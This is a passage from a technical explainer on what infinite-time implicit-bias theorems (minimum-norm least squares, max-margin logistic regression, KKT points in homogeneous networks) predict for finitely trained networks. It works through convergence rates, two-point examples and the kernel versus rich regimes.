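# What infinite-time implicit-bias theorems predict about networks trained for a finite time

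## What implicit-bias theorems say and what they assume

Implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, when no term in the loss favors those solutions. The loss measures how badly a model's outputs match the labels in the training data. Training starts from some initial weights, the adjustable numbers in the model, and lowers the loss step by step. The standard method, gradient descent, computes how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η scales each step. Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples, and in that case many weight settings usually give zero training error. Which of these settings training reaches determines how the model behaves on inputs outside the training set.

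Different models can fit the same training data exactly and still give different outputs on new inputs. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a test case with a linear model whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example, the input (1, 2) with target 1. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits this example exactly, including (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (3, −1). On the new input (1, 0), those three models output 1, 0 and 3.

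A model can fit its training data exactly and still be useless on new examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes one way to build such a linear model, which is to force it to match the correct labels on the training data and random labels on the test data. The model then has no training error but does no better than chance on the test set. So the training data alone cannot explain why trained models often do well on new examples. The explanation also needs inductive bias, which is everything other than the training data that makes a learning process prefer one solution: architecture, initialisation, optimiser, schedule and regularisation. Implicit bias is the part that comes from the training algorithm without an explicit penalty. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes the ideal result as a function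 R of the weights such that training ends at the solution with the lowest R among those that fit the data. A formula for R is a closed-form bias.

### Least squares and the minimum-norm solution

Linear regression has such a formula, and the proof is short. The model outputs w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, and the loss is the sum of (w·xₙ − yₙ)² over the training examples. Suppose the model has more weights than examples and at least one exact fit exists. If gradient descent brings the loss to zero, it converges to the exact fit closest in Euclidean distance to the starting weights. If the weights start at zero, this is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), so R(w) = ‖w‖.

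Gunasekar and colleagues point out that the gradient of the loss on one example is always a multiple of that example's input vector, so every update adds a combination of training inputs to the weights. The weights therefore always equal the starting weights plus some combination of training inputs. Only one exact fit has this form, and it is the one nearest the start. In the two-weight example, a start at zero confines the weights to multiples of (1, 2). The fit requires c(1, 2)·(1, 2) = 5c = 1, so training ends at (0.2, 0.4), with norm 0.45. By the same reasoning, a start at (1, 1) leads to (0.6, 0.2). On the new input (1, 0), the two runs output 0.2 and 0.6.

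This argument doesn't depend on the step size or on how many examples enter each gradient, so the result holds for mini-batches (small random subsets of the data) and for any learning rates that bring the loss to zero. If the weights start at zero, it also holds with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. By contrast, Gunasekar and colleagues show that for natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient according to the current weights, different step sizes generally lead to different exact fits.

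### Logistic regression and the max-margin direction

Classification needs a different kind of statement, because its usual losses have no minimum. For an example with input xₙ and label yₙ = ±1, the correct-class score u = yₙ w·xₙ is positive when the model classifies the example correctly, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−u)). This loss falls towards zero as u grows but never reaches it. On separable data, meaning data that the model can classify without error, multiplying all the weights of an error-free classifier by ten lowers its loss. Gradient descent therefore drives the weights to infinity, and there is no final weight vector. The direction w/‖w‖ may still converge, and for a linear classifier the direction alone determines every predicted class.

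Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it does. Their theorem covers every linearly separable dataset, every starting point, smooth decreasing losses with an exponential tail (the logistic loss among them), and every fixed learning rate below a bound that depends on the loss and the data. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

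where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. As t grows, the first term swamps the second, and w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

This limit, ŵ, is the max-margin direction, which means that no other direction has a larger normalised margin. The normalised margin of a model is its smallest correct-class score on the training set after scaling the weights to norm one. For a linear classifier that separates the data, it equals the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. Support vector machines maximise this distance explicitly. Gradient descent reaches the same maximum in the limit, although its loss has no margin term.

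This happens because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. For large u the loss is almost exactly e^(−u), and so is the example's coefficient in the gradient. If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the first counts e² ≈ 7 times as much as the second. Once the weights have grown tenfold in the same direction, the scores are 100 and 120, and the ratio is e²⁰, almost half a billion. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, still move the weights. Their accumulated updates outgrow the initial weights, so the direction of the weights becomes a non-negative combination of support vectors. For a linear model, that property is enough to identify the maximum margin.

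Several details of the theorem are easy to overlook when applying it. The limit does not depend on the starting point, whereas for least squares the starting point determines which solution gradient descent reaches. Training approaches the limit only logarithmically in the number of steps. A loss with a polynomial tail has a different bias, as Vardi notes. A model with a constant term b, added in the usual way by appending a 1 to every input, converges to the solution that minimises ‖w‖² + b² rather than to the standard support vector machine.

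### Homogeneous networks and KKT points

The result for deep networks assumes that the network is homogeneous. A network is homogeneous of degree D if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^D. A D-layer network with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, has this property if it has no bias terms and no skip connections (paths that add a layer's input to its output). For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this type multiplies its output by eight. Scaling the weights does not change the predicted classes, so they again depend only on the direction of the weights. If θ is the vector of all weights and f(θ; x) is the network's output, the normalised margin is the smallest value of yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) on the training set, divided by ‖θ‖^D.

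The theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights then follow a continuous curve, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where L is the training loss. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assumed a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail, a mild regularity condition that almost every common architecture meets, and a moment in training at which the loss is low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy. From that moment on, they proved, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, the loss goes to zero and the norm of the weights goes to infinity. Every direction that the weights approach again and again is the direction of a KKT point of this problem:

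minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Minimising the norm here is equivalent to maximising the margin. Along a direction with normalised margin γ, the smallest score reaches 1 when the weights have norm γ^(−1/D), so the shortest admissible weight vector points in the direction with the largest γ.

Lyu and Li could not rule out that the parameter direction θ/‖θ‖ keeps moving forever, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles endlessly. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for homogeneous networks built from standard layers such as linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling. They proved that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges.

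A KKT point, short for Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, is a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, write out the four conditions for the margin problem. There must be multipliers ν₁, …, νₙ, one for each training example, with:

1. Stationarity: θ = Σᵢ νᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights.
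2. Primal feasibility: yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.
3. Dual feasibility: νᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.
4. Complementary slackness: νᵢ = 0 for every i with yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) ≠ 1.

Together, these make the weights a sum of per-example gradients, to which only the examples exactly on the margin contribute. Haim and colleagues used this to reconstruct training data from a trained classifier's weights, by searching for inputs and multipliers that satisfy stationarity and dual feasibility. From networks trained on 500 images, they recovered a large share of the training images. Stationarity must therefore hold closely enough after finite training to carry information about the data, at least in runs designed to suit the theorem. However, *Data Reconstruction* (2026) points out that the theory behind the method is incomplete, and that the conditions do not necessarily single out the true training examples.

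#### A KKT point may have a poor margin

The KKT conditions guarantee the maximum margin in linear classification, but not in deep networks. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a counterexample with two hidden ReLU neurons and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose that at the start the first neuron is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither. The second neuron receives no gradient, so its weights never change. The first must therefore classify both inputs, which point in nearly opposite directions, and the network's weights converge in direction to a solution where this neuron has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2. This solution is a KKT point with squared norm 8 and normalised margin 1/8.

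A network that points a separate neuron at each input brings both scores to 1 with a squared norm of about 3.9, which gives a normalised margin of about 0.26. Gradient flow therefore approaches a point with less than half the margin that the same architecture can reach, and that point is not even a local optimum. The gap can be arbitrarily large. With the inputs at (±1, 0.01), the same calculation gives squared norms of 200 for gradient flow's limit and 4 for the network with separate neurons, a fiftyfold difference in margin.

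Vardi and colleagues show that standard random initialisation produces the bad start with a fixed positive probability. The geometry of the first example puts that probability at about six in a thousand for initial weights with no preferred direction, so the example is better evidence of what the theorem permits than of what usually happens. In fully connected linear networks of any depth, however, gradient flow reaches the global optimum of the margin problem. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the KKT point is at least a local optimum if every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input from every training example. Anyone claiming "maximum margin" for a ReLU network has to establish a condition of this kind, because the theorem of Lyu and Li does not guarantee one.

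### The assumptions beside a practical run

Haim and colleagues chose their training set-up to fit the theory, so their networks are a useful standard of comparison. The last column of the table describes usual practice for a large language model.

| Assumption | Which theorems need it | Run built to fit (Haim and colleagues) | Typical large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless time | All three, for the exact limit | A million passes over the data | A fixed budget, often with few passes over most of the data |
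| Loss to zero | All three | Below 10⁻⁶ | Well above zero |
| Separable data | Both classification theorems; least squares needs an exact fit | Yes: zero training errors on 500 images | No: the same words continue in different ways |
| Tiny steps | The ReLU theorem; logistic regression needs only a bounded rate | Constant rate of 0.01 | A rate that rises at first and then decays |
| No weight decay | All three | Plain gradient descent | Weight decay at every step |
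| Homogeneity | The deep-network theorem; linear models without a constant term have it with D = 1 | ReLU layers, with biases only in the first | Skip connections, normalisation layers, softmax attention |
| Full batches | Both classification theorems as stated; least squares does not | Yes | Mini-batches |

The optimiser is another difference. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, describe Adam and Muon as near-universal in training large language models. These alternatives to plain gradient descent favour margins measured in other norms.

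If a run meets every assumption of a theorem except infinite training time, the theorem still applies and the weights are moving toward the limit it predicts, so what matters is how far they have come. The classification theorems don't apply at all to data that are not separable, because both require a model that classifies the whole training set correctly. Text is the clearest example, since a training corpus contains identical passages followed by different next words, and no model can give all of those words probability one. An image classifier with 100% training accuracy comes much closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions.

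*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the KKT result from homogeneous networks to near-homogeneous ones, whose departure from exact scaling grows more slowly than the output as the weights grow. The extension covers skip connections, bias terms and smooth activation functions such as GELU. Perfect training accuracy is no longer enough as a starting condition; the loss must first fall below a threshold that shrinks as the departure from homogeneity grows. The result still does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, and the standard transformer used in today's language models contains both.

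### Kinds of prediction

Whether a gap matters depends on what the theorem is meant to predict. The coarsest target is test error, a single average over new inputs that resemble the training data. Predicting test error from a margin or a norm requires a second theorem, a generalisation bound, and Vardi considers it unclear how tight the known bounds for neural networks are. Even for linear models, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports that the size of the minimum norm does not predict how well a model generalises.

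The margin is a more specific target and closer to what the theorems prove. For linear classifiers, they give its limiting value, which can be computed from the data. For homogeneous networks, they prove that the smoothed margin does not fall late in training, but they do not determine its limiting value.

Predictions about the weights are more detailed still. The least-squares theorem gives every weight exactly, and the logistic-regression theorem gives the direction of the weight vector. The deep-network theorem gives four conditions that many different weight vectors may satisfy.

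None of the three theorems mentions the learned algorithm, which is the sequence of computations the network uses to turn an input into an answer. To predict that algorithm from the theorems, a researcher would have to solve the margin problem for the task and then work out what the solution computes.

The most detailed prediction would be of a network's outputs on particular new inputs, especially inputs unlike the training data. Fitting the training data well does little to determine these outputs. In the two-neuron example, the KKT network and the better network both give the two training inputs a score of exactly 1. But on the new input (0, 1), the KKT network outputs 4 and the better network outputs 0.47, and on (1, −¼) they output 0 and 0.88 respectively. Knowing the exact weights would be enough to compute such outputs, but for a deep network the theorem only narrows the set of candidate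 networks without identifying which one training reaches.

Once the target is clear, a reader with a theorem and a trained network can make the checks in this order:

1. Did training last long enough for even a linear classifier to come near its limit?
2. How large were the initial weights, given the loss at which training ended?
3. Did training stop while the loss was still well above zero?
4. What did the learning rate and its schedule change?
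5. How strong was the weight decay?
6. Does the trained network show the predicted bias when someone measures it?

The most detailed predictions come next and concern the algorithm a small network learns for modular addition, what a formula for the bias would need to contain, and the goals a large model might acquire.

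## How much training a linear classifier needs to approach the limit

The max-margin theorem gives the direction that a linear classifier's weights approach on separable data, and Soudry and colleagues also worked out how fast they approach it. With a constant learning rate, the training loss falls roughly as 1/t after t steps, and the norm of the weights grows as log t. The alignment error, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction, shrinks only as 1/log² t on almost every dataset. They also constructed a dataset that meets these rates, up to a possible log log t factor, so no proof could give faster rates in general.

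The rates leave out the constants, which depend on the data and can matter more than the rates. An example with an exact solution shows both.

### Two training points

Take two training points that, once multiplied by their labels, are (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The loss is the exponential loss e^(−u), which has the same tail as the logistic loss, averaged over the two points:

L = ½(e^(−w₁) + e^(−0.1w₂)).

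Under gradient flow each weight responds to only one of the points, so the equations separate into dw₁/dt = ½e^(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 0.05e^(−0.1w₂). Starting from zero weights, the solution is

w₁ = log(1 + t/2) and w₂ = 10 log(1 + 0.005t).

The max-margin solution ŵ is (1, 10), so w₂/w₁ must approach 10. The largest possible normalised margin is 1/√101, or about 0.0995.

| Time t | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Angle to the limit | Normalised margin, as a share of the maximum |
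|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 38° | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.084 | 2.9 | 13° | 95% |
| 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 | 3.0° | 99.3% |
| 10¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 1.2° | 99.8% |
| 2 × 10²⁰⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁹ | 9.9 | 0.06° | 99.99% |

For large t, the ratio is almost exactly 10(1 − 2/k) at t = 2 × 10^k. It reaches 8 at t = 2 × 10¹⁰ and 9 at t = 2 × 10²⁰. Halving the ratio's distance from its limit of 10 therefore requires roughly squaring the training time.

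Gradient descent with a small learning rate η covers a flow time of about η per step, so a real run's flow time is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. Haim and colleagues took a million steps at a rate of 0.01, which comes to a flow time of 10,000. In the two-point example, the ratio at that time is 4.6.

### Why the direction lags behind the loss

The 1/t rate for the loss follows from a bound on the gradient. For the exponential loss, the gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights in that sum add up to L. If no input is longer than 1, the length of the gradient lies between γL and L, where γ is the largest normalised margin. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so dL/dt lies between −L² and −γ²L². Integrating gives the bounds that Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage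 gradient descent dynamics*, uses as a starting point:

1/(1/L(0) + t) ≤ L(t) ≤ 1/(1/L(0) + γ²t).

In the two-point example γ² is 1/101 and the loss at late times is about 101/t, which is the slow end of this range.

The norm of the weights grows roughly as log t, because an exponential loss of 1/t requires scores of about log t and a linear model's scores grow in proportion to its weights.

The direction converges more slowly because training never removes the part of the weights at right angles to ŵ. In the example, the length of this part starts at zero, reaches 4.40 at t = 1,000 and levels off at 4.58. The part along ŵ keeps growing, so the angle between the weights and ŵ shrinks. At t = 10⁶ the weights have a norm of 86, so the angle is about 4.58/86 = 0.053 radians, or three degrees.

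The offset comes from the unequal lengths of the inputs. When the two points have equal scores, the short one's score rises 100 times more slowly, because its length scales both the gradient and the score. The two scores rise at the same rate only when the short point's score is lower by log 100, or about 4.6, because its exponential weight in the gradient is then 100 times as large as the long point's. The gap then stays constant.

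The same is true of almost every dataset. Soudry and colleagues proved that the remainder added to ŵ log t stays bounded, so the angle to the limit is at most a constant divided by log t. For a small angle a, 1 − cos a is about a²/2, which gives the 1/log² t rate for the alignment error.

The theorem also gives a way to estimate the limit from an unfinished run. Subtracting the weights at one late time from those at a later time cancels the part of the remainder that has settled, leaving a vector that points along ŵ. Between t = 10⁵ and t = 10⁶, the weights in the example change by (2.30, 23.0), a ratio of 9.99, although the ratio of the weights themselves has reached only 6.5. Anyone who has the training data can instead compute ŵ directly with a support vector machine solver and measure the angle between it and the weights.

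### Which predictions hold early

At t = 1,000 the weights in the example are still 13 degrees from their limiting direction, yet the normalised margin is already 95% of its maximum. By then, someone could rely on the theorem to predict whether training finds a large margin, but they might have to wait much longer for it to predict how the classifier treats a particular new input. For example, the limiting classifier gives the input (1, −0.11) a negative score, proportional to 1 − 1.1, but the trained classifier gives it a positive score until w₂/w₁ passes 9.09, at about t = 2 × 10²².

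The early margin is partly luck, however. In general, the gap to the best margin is only guaranteed to shrink as 1/log t, and the margin lost at a given angle depends on the side from which the weights approach the limit. If training starts at (0, 100) instead of at zero, the weights at t = 1,000 are about (6.2, 100). They are only two degrees from the limit, but the normalised margin is 62% of its maximum. The run that started at zero has a much better margin, even though it is six times further from the limit in angle. Computing the margin is therefore safer than inferring it from the angle.

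Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, for 4,000 epochs (passes over the data). Their theorem does not cover this kind of network, but the run shows a similar pattern. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 3 × 10⁻⁵, while the norm of the last layer only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. Most of the improvement in validation error, a coarse measure taken on data not used for training, came in the first tenth of the run. The error fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 9.1% by epoch 400 and 8.9% by the end.

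Over the same period the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. It can rise even while the classifier's direction is still improving. If the max-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the growing weight norm keeps increasing the loss on that example, and in the linear case the validation loss rises at least as fast as log t.

### How soon the weights point roughly the right way

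Bao's paper asks how long the weights take to reach a moderate alignment error, which the asymptotic rate does not describe well. Write V for the alignment error, ρ for the norm of the starting weights and κ for a positive constant that depends on the data. If the weights start no more than 90 degrees from the limit, then during the early stage

V(t) ≤ V(0) − (κγ²/2) log(1 + log(L(0)γ²t)/(ργ² + log 2)).

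The alignment error thus falls at least as fast as a multiple of log log t. Weights that start further away first cross into the right half of the space, and Bao also bounds the time this takes. When the steps are small, a lower bound of the same log log form shows that the alignment can't improve faster than this, apart from constants.

The result covers only alignment errors above a threshold set by the dataset. The threshold is at most 1 − γ, and it falls to about 1 − √γ in the best case, when the average input lies almost exactly along the max-margin direction. With a margin of 0.1, the strongest alignment the result can guarantee is a cosine between 0.1 and 0.32, depending on the dataset, or an angle between 84 and 72 degrees. This is better than no alignment, but far from enough to predict the classifier.

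The theorem adds nothing for the two-point example. Both points are support vectors, which is the least favourable case, and the guaranteed cosine with the limit stays below 0.0995. Gradient flow from a point near zero initially moves along the average input, (0.5, 0.05), which already has a cosine of 0.2 with the limit.

The explicit time is also far too large to use as an estimate, because it is doubly exponential in 1/(κγ²). The formula gives a sufficient time of around e^(10²⁰) to reach a cosine of 0.5 with the limit when the dataset has a margin of 0.5, its average input has a score of 0.9 along the max-margin direction, and the classifier starts near zero at right angles to the limit. In Bao's own simulations at a margin of 0.5, gradient descent reached that cosine in 17 steps.

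Those simulations used 50 points in the plane, with margins from 0.1 to 0.5, and the weights reached a cosine of 0.999 within 195 steps in every case. In the two-point example, the same alignment takes until t ≈ 5 million. The difference probably lies in the data. At Bao's learning rate of 1/1,024, 195 steps amount to a flow time of about 0.2, too short for the loss to fall by more than about a fifth. The weights were still small, so every step pointed roughly along the average input, which in these datasets was probably close to the max-margin direction. Such an early match is therefore weak evidence that training has begun to maximise the margin.

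Bao proves that some alignment occurs before the asymptotic regime and describes how it scales. Bao leaves open whether a proof can reach the much better alignment seen in simulations, and what happens with larger steps. The argument uses only the geometry of the dataset and cannot give a stronger result without extra assumptions. It also relies on the gradient being a weighted sum of fixed input vectors, whereas in a deep network the corresponding vectors change as the weights change.

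### Test error at any stopping time

Good test performance does not have to wait for the limit. Shamir (2021), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, considers a linear classifier trained on m examples from a distribution that some classifier separates with margin γ. Starting from zero, after T steps the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most of order

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m),

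apart from constants and logarithmic factors. This holds at every T with high probability for gradient flow and gradient descent. For stochastic gradient descent, Shamir bounds the expected error of the average of the weights over the run. Training longer than about m steps stops improving the bound, but it never makes it worse.

The proof replaces the maximum margin on every example with a decent margin on most of them. For gradient flow with the exponential loss it goes as follows:

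1. After time T the average loss is at most 1/(γ²T).
2. When the loss is ε, the norm of the weights is at most 2 log(1/ε)/γ. A max-margin classifier of half that norm would already have a loss of ε or less, and gradient flow never ends up more than twice as far from zero as such a classifier.
3. If the average loss is ε, at most a fraction p of the examples can have a loss of ε/p or more. All the others have a high score, and because the norm is limited, they have a large normalised score as well.

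For any α between 0 and 1, all but a fraction (γ²T)^(−α) of the examples have a normalised score of at least (1 − α)γ/2. For instance, with γ²T = 10,000 and α = ½, 99% of the examples have a normalised score of at least γ/4. A standard generalisation bound then gives a bound on test error.

In the two-point example, the formula guarantees both points at least a quarter of the maximum margin just after t = 404, when the actual margin is 91% of the maximum. The guarantee can never exceed half of the maximum, so the max-margin theorem is still needed to show that the classifier converges to the max-margin direction.

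Shamir also shows that the guarantee is close to the best possible, using a dataset with most examples at (1, 0) and a small group at (−½, 3γ). Gradient descent first fits the majority and misclassifies the small group, then corrects this slowly. In the worst case, classifying all m examples correctly takes on the order of m/γ² steps. This is a long time when γ is small, but far shorter than the times in the last row of the table.

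A linear classifier can reach a low test error while its direction is still far from the max-margin solution, as Shamir found with handwritten digits. Shamir took the 4s and 7s from the MNIST dataset and removed 212 images that a linear classifier got wrong, which left 13,905 separable images with a margin γ of 0.0187. After 100,000 steps on 10,000 of these, the normalised weights were still at a distance of at least 0.56 from the max-margin solution, an angle of about 33 degrees. The test error stayed close to the training error throughout and levelled off at a small value. The distance alone would guarantee no training errors only if it were below γ. At the asymptotic rate, that would take more than e^(1/γ) steps, or about 10²³, even before constants.

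The bound explains the shape of these curves better than their height. With γ = 0.0187 and m = 10,000, the term 1/(γ²m) alone is 0.29, while the measured test error was below 2%. The theorem also assumes that the distribution itself is separable, so it doesn't apply when some labels are wrong, and stopping times then matter in a different way. For deep networks, step 2 fails as it stands because it relies on the loss being convex, which guarantees that moving from the current weights straight toward any weights with lower loss initially reduces the loss. A network's loss need not have this property.

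### Faster steps

The slow rates assume a constant learning rate. As the loss falls, the gradient shrinks with it, and each step moves the weights less than the one before. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, proved what happens if the learning rate grows to compensate. For the exponential loss and n examples drawn from a continuous distribution, the distance between the normalised weights and the max-margin direction is of order

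- log n/log t with a constant learning rate;
- log n/t with a learning rate equal to 1 divided by the current loss.

Dividing the gradient by the loss makes each update a weighted average of the label-adjusted inputs, with a length between γ and 1. The norm of the weights then grows in proportion to t instead of log t. The sideways offset stays bounded, so it shrinks much faster relative to the norm.

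The gain is easy to compute for gradient flow, because changing the learning rate changes the speed along the path but not the path itself. If every step uses a rate of 1/L, reaching a point on the path in the example takes about w₁ + 10w₂ steps. The ratio w₂/w₁ then reaches 6.5 after about 870 steps and 9.9 after about 46,000, instead of at t = 2 × 10²⁰⁰. But reaching 9.9 still requires a loss of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁹, and by then the learning rate has grown to about 2 × 10¹⁹⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent such a loss, since its smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. For a run with small steps, the final loss therefore shows how close the run is to the limit better than the number of steps does.

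The factor log n is also new. Earlier results gave the rate in t but not how it depends on the size of the dataset. Ji and Telgarsky show that the factor is unavoidable with a dataset of one point at (0.1, 0) and n − 1 copies of (0.2, 0.2). The sideways offset for this dataset eventually exceeds log n − log 2, which is about 13 for a million examples, so a distance of 0.01 requires weights with a norm of at least 1,300. Reaching that norm with a constant learning rate would take well over 10⁵⁰ steps.

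Ji and Telgarsky note that practitioners rarely use such aggressive steps, and that it is unclear whether the analysis carries over to deep learning, where learning rates are often constant or decreasing. Other recent work makes the loss fall faster, which is not by itself evidence that the direction improves as much. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, study large constant steps, which make the loss oscillate before it falls. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) obtains a near-exponential decrease without oscillation by adapting the steps.

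### What carries over to networks

Growing weights also dilute a fixed offset in at least one nonlinear model. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analysed a network with two ReLU neurons and two training inputs, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. Gradient descent converges to the best decision boundary, which is at 0, as far as possible from both inputs. The boundary's position during training is (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where wⱼ and bⱼ are the input weight and bias of neuron j. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows only as log t. The boundary's distance from 0 therefore shrinks only as 1/log t, for almost every starting point at which the network already classifies both inputs correctly.

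Of the 10,000 random initialisations Smorodinsky and colleagues tried, 2,368 reached a low training loss. For about a tenth of these, the numerator settles at 1 or more. Bringing the boundary within 0.01 of its best position then requires a denominator of about 100, which takes a training time of roughly e¹⁰⁰. If the numerator is 1, bringing the boundary within 0.1 requires a denominator of only about 10, which ordinary training can reach. So in this network, too, a rough prediction can succeed long before an exact one. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow dynamics can arise in a part of them. They also warn that dividing the learning rate by the loss is risky in a ReLU network, because one oversized step can switch a neuron off permanently.

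For deeper homogeneous networks of degree D, Lyu and Li proved that the norm of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/D). Between t = 10⁶ and t = 10¹², the norm doubles in the linear case but grows by only about 26% in a three-layer network. They do not show how fast the direction of the weights approaches its KKT point.

Even the margin can lag in such networks. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST at a constant learning rate of 0.01, and after 10,000 epochs its normalised margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and still rising. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ in the same number of epochs, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The constant-rate run therefore had 100% training accuracy but less than a sixth of the margin reached by the other run. In the two-point example, the margin was close to its maximum after a thousand units of time,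 but we can tell only because we know the maximum. Nobody can usually compute the maximum for a deep network, and a margin that has almost stopped rising may still be far below it.

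## How the scale of initialisation and the final loss decide between limits

On separable data, a linear classifier approaches the same direction from every starting point, so the only uncertainty after finite training is how close it has come to that direction. For deeper networks, however, two correct theorems can give different limits for the same network and data.

*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) adapts a theorem about large initial weights from earlier work by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach. Suppose the network outputs zero at the start and its starting weights are multiplied by α. If α grows while the training time stays fixed, the network's outputs approach those of a linear model whose features are the gradients ∇f(θ; x) at the starting weights. This is the kernel regime, in which training barely changes the features. If trained for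 long enough, the linear model converges to its max-margin solution.

The other theorem, by Lyu and Li, fixes the initialisation scale α and lets training time go to infinity. The weights then approach a KKT point of the margin problem for the whole network. This is the rich regime, where the features change and the solution is often sparse. We therefore get the kernel solution if α goes to infinity before time does, and the rich solution if time goes first.

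Under the squared loss, the weights settle at finite values, and for large initialisation scale α the network stays close to the linear model throughout training. Under the logistic or exponential loss, the weights keep growing, so any starting point eventually becomes small in comparison. A real run has a finite α and a finite stopping time, so its outcome under these two losses depends on how α and the stopping time compare.

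### The diagonal linear network

Moroshko and colleagues locate the changeover in a model simple enough to solve, the diagonal linear network of depth D. Its output is

f(u; x) = Σᵢ (u₊,ᵢ^D − u₋,ᵢ^D) xᵢ.

The output is linear in the input x, with effective weights wᵢ = u₊,ᵢ^D − u₋,ᵢ^D. The network can therefore represent exactly the same classifiers as a plain linear model, and differs only in the path training takes through them. Every u starts at α, so the effective weights start at zero for any α.

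At depth two, gradient flow moves the effective weights according to

dwᵢ/dt = 4√(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) · gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the rate at which a plain linear classifier would change the same weight. Each effective weight thus has its own learning rate. While the weights are much smaller than α², all the rates are close to 8α², and the network trains like a linear classifier. It heads for the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, the usual Euclidean length, among those that give every example a score of at least 1. Once a weight is much larger than α², its rate is about 4|wᵢ|. Large weights then grow faster than small ones, which favours a small ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, and hence sparse solutions.

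The same equation suggests where the boundary lies. To reach a loss of ε, the effective weights must grow roughly in proportion to log(1/ε), and they outgrow the initial scale when log(1/ε) becomes comparable to α^D. Moroshko and colleagues prove this for the exponential loss and any depth of at least two, letting α go to infinity and ε to zero together:

- If log(1/ε) grows more slowly than α^D, training reaches the ℓ2 solution.
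- If α^D/log(1/ε) approaches a positive constant μ, training reaches the solution with the smallest value of a function Q_μ, provided the support vectors are stable.
- If log(1/ε) grows faster than α^D, training reaches the ℓ1 solution, under the same proviso.

The boundary of the kernel regime is therefore ε = exp(−Θ(α^D)), where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor".

### The function between the two norms

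For depth two, Q_μ(w) is the sum of q(wᵢ/μ) over all the effective weights, with

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, so for large μ the function ranks solutions as the ℓ2 norm does. For large |z|, q(z) is about |z| log|z|, so the ranking approaches that of the ℓ1 norm as μ shrinks.

The function comes from *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020), which studies the same network in regression with the squared loss. There μ is α^D, and training to zero loss gives an exact closed-form bias for every α. Solving the training dynamics gives wᵢ = 2α² sinh(sᵢ) at any time, where the vector s is a combination of training inputs. The vector with entries arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) is therefore also a combination of training inputs. If training minimises some function subject to fitting the data, the gradient of that function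 at the solution must be such a combination too. Taking the arcsinh as this gradient and integrating gives q.

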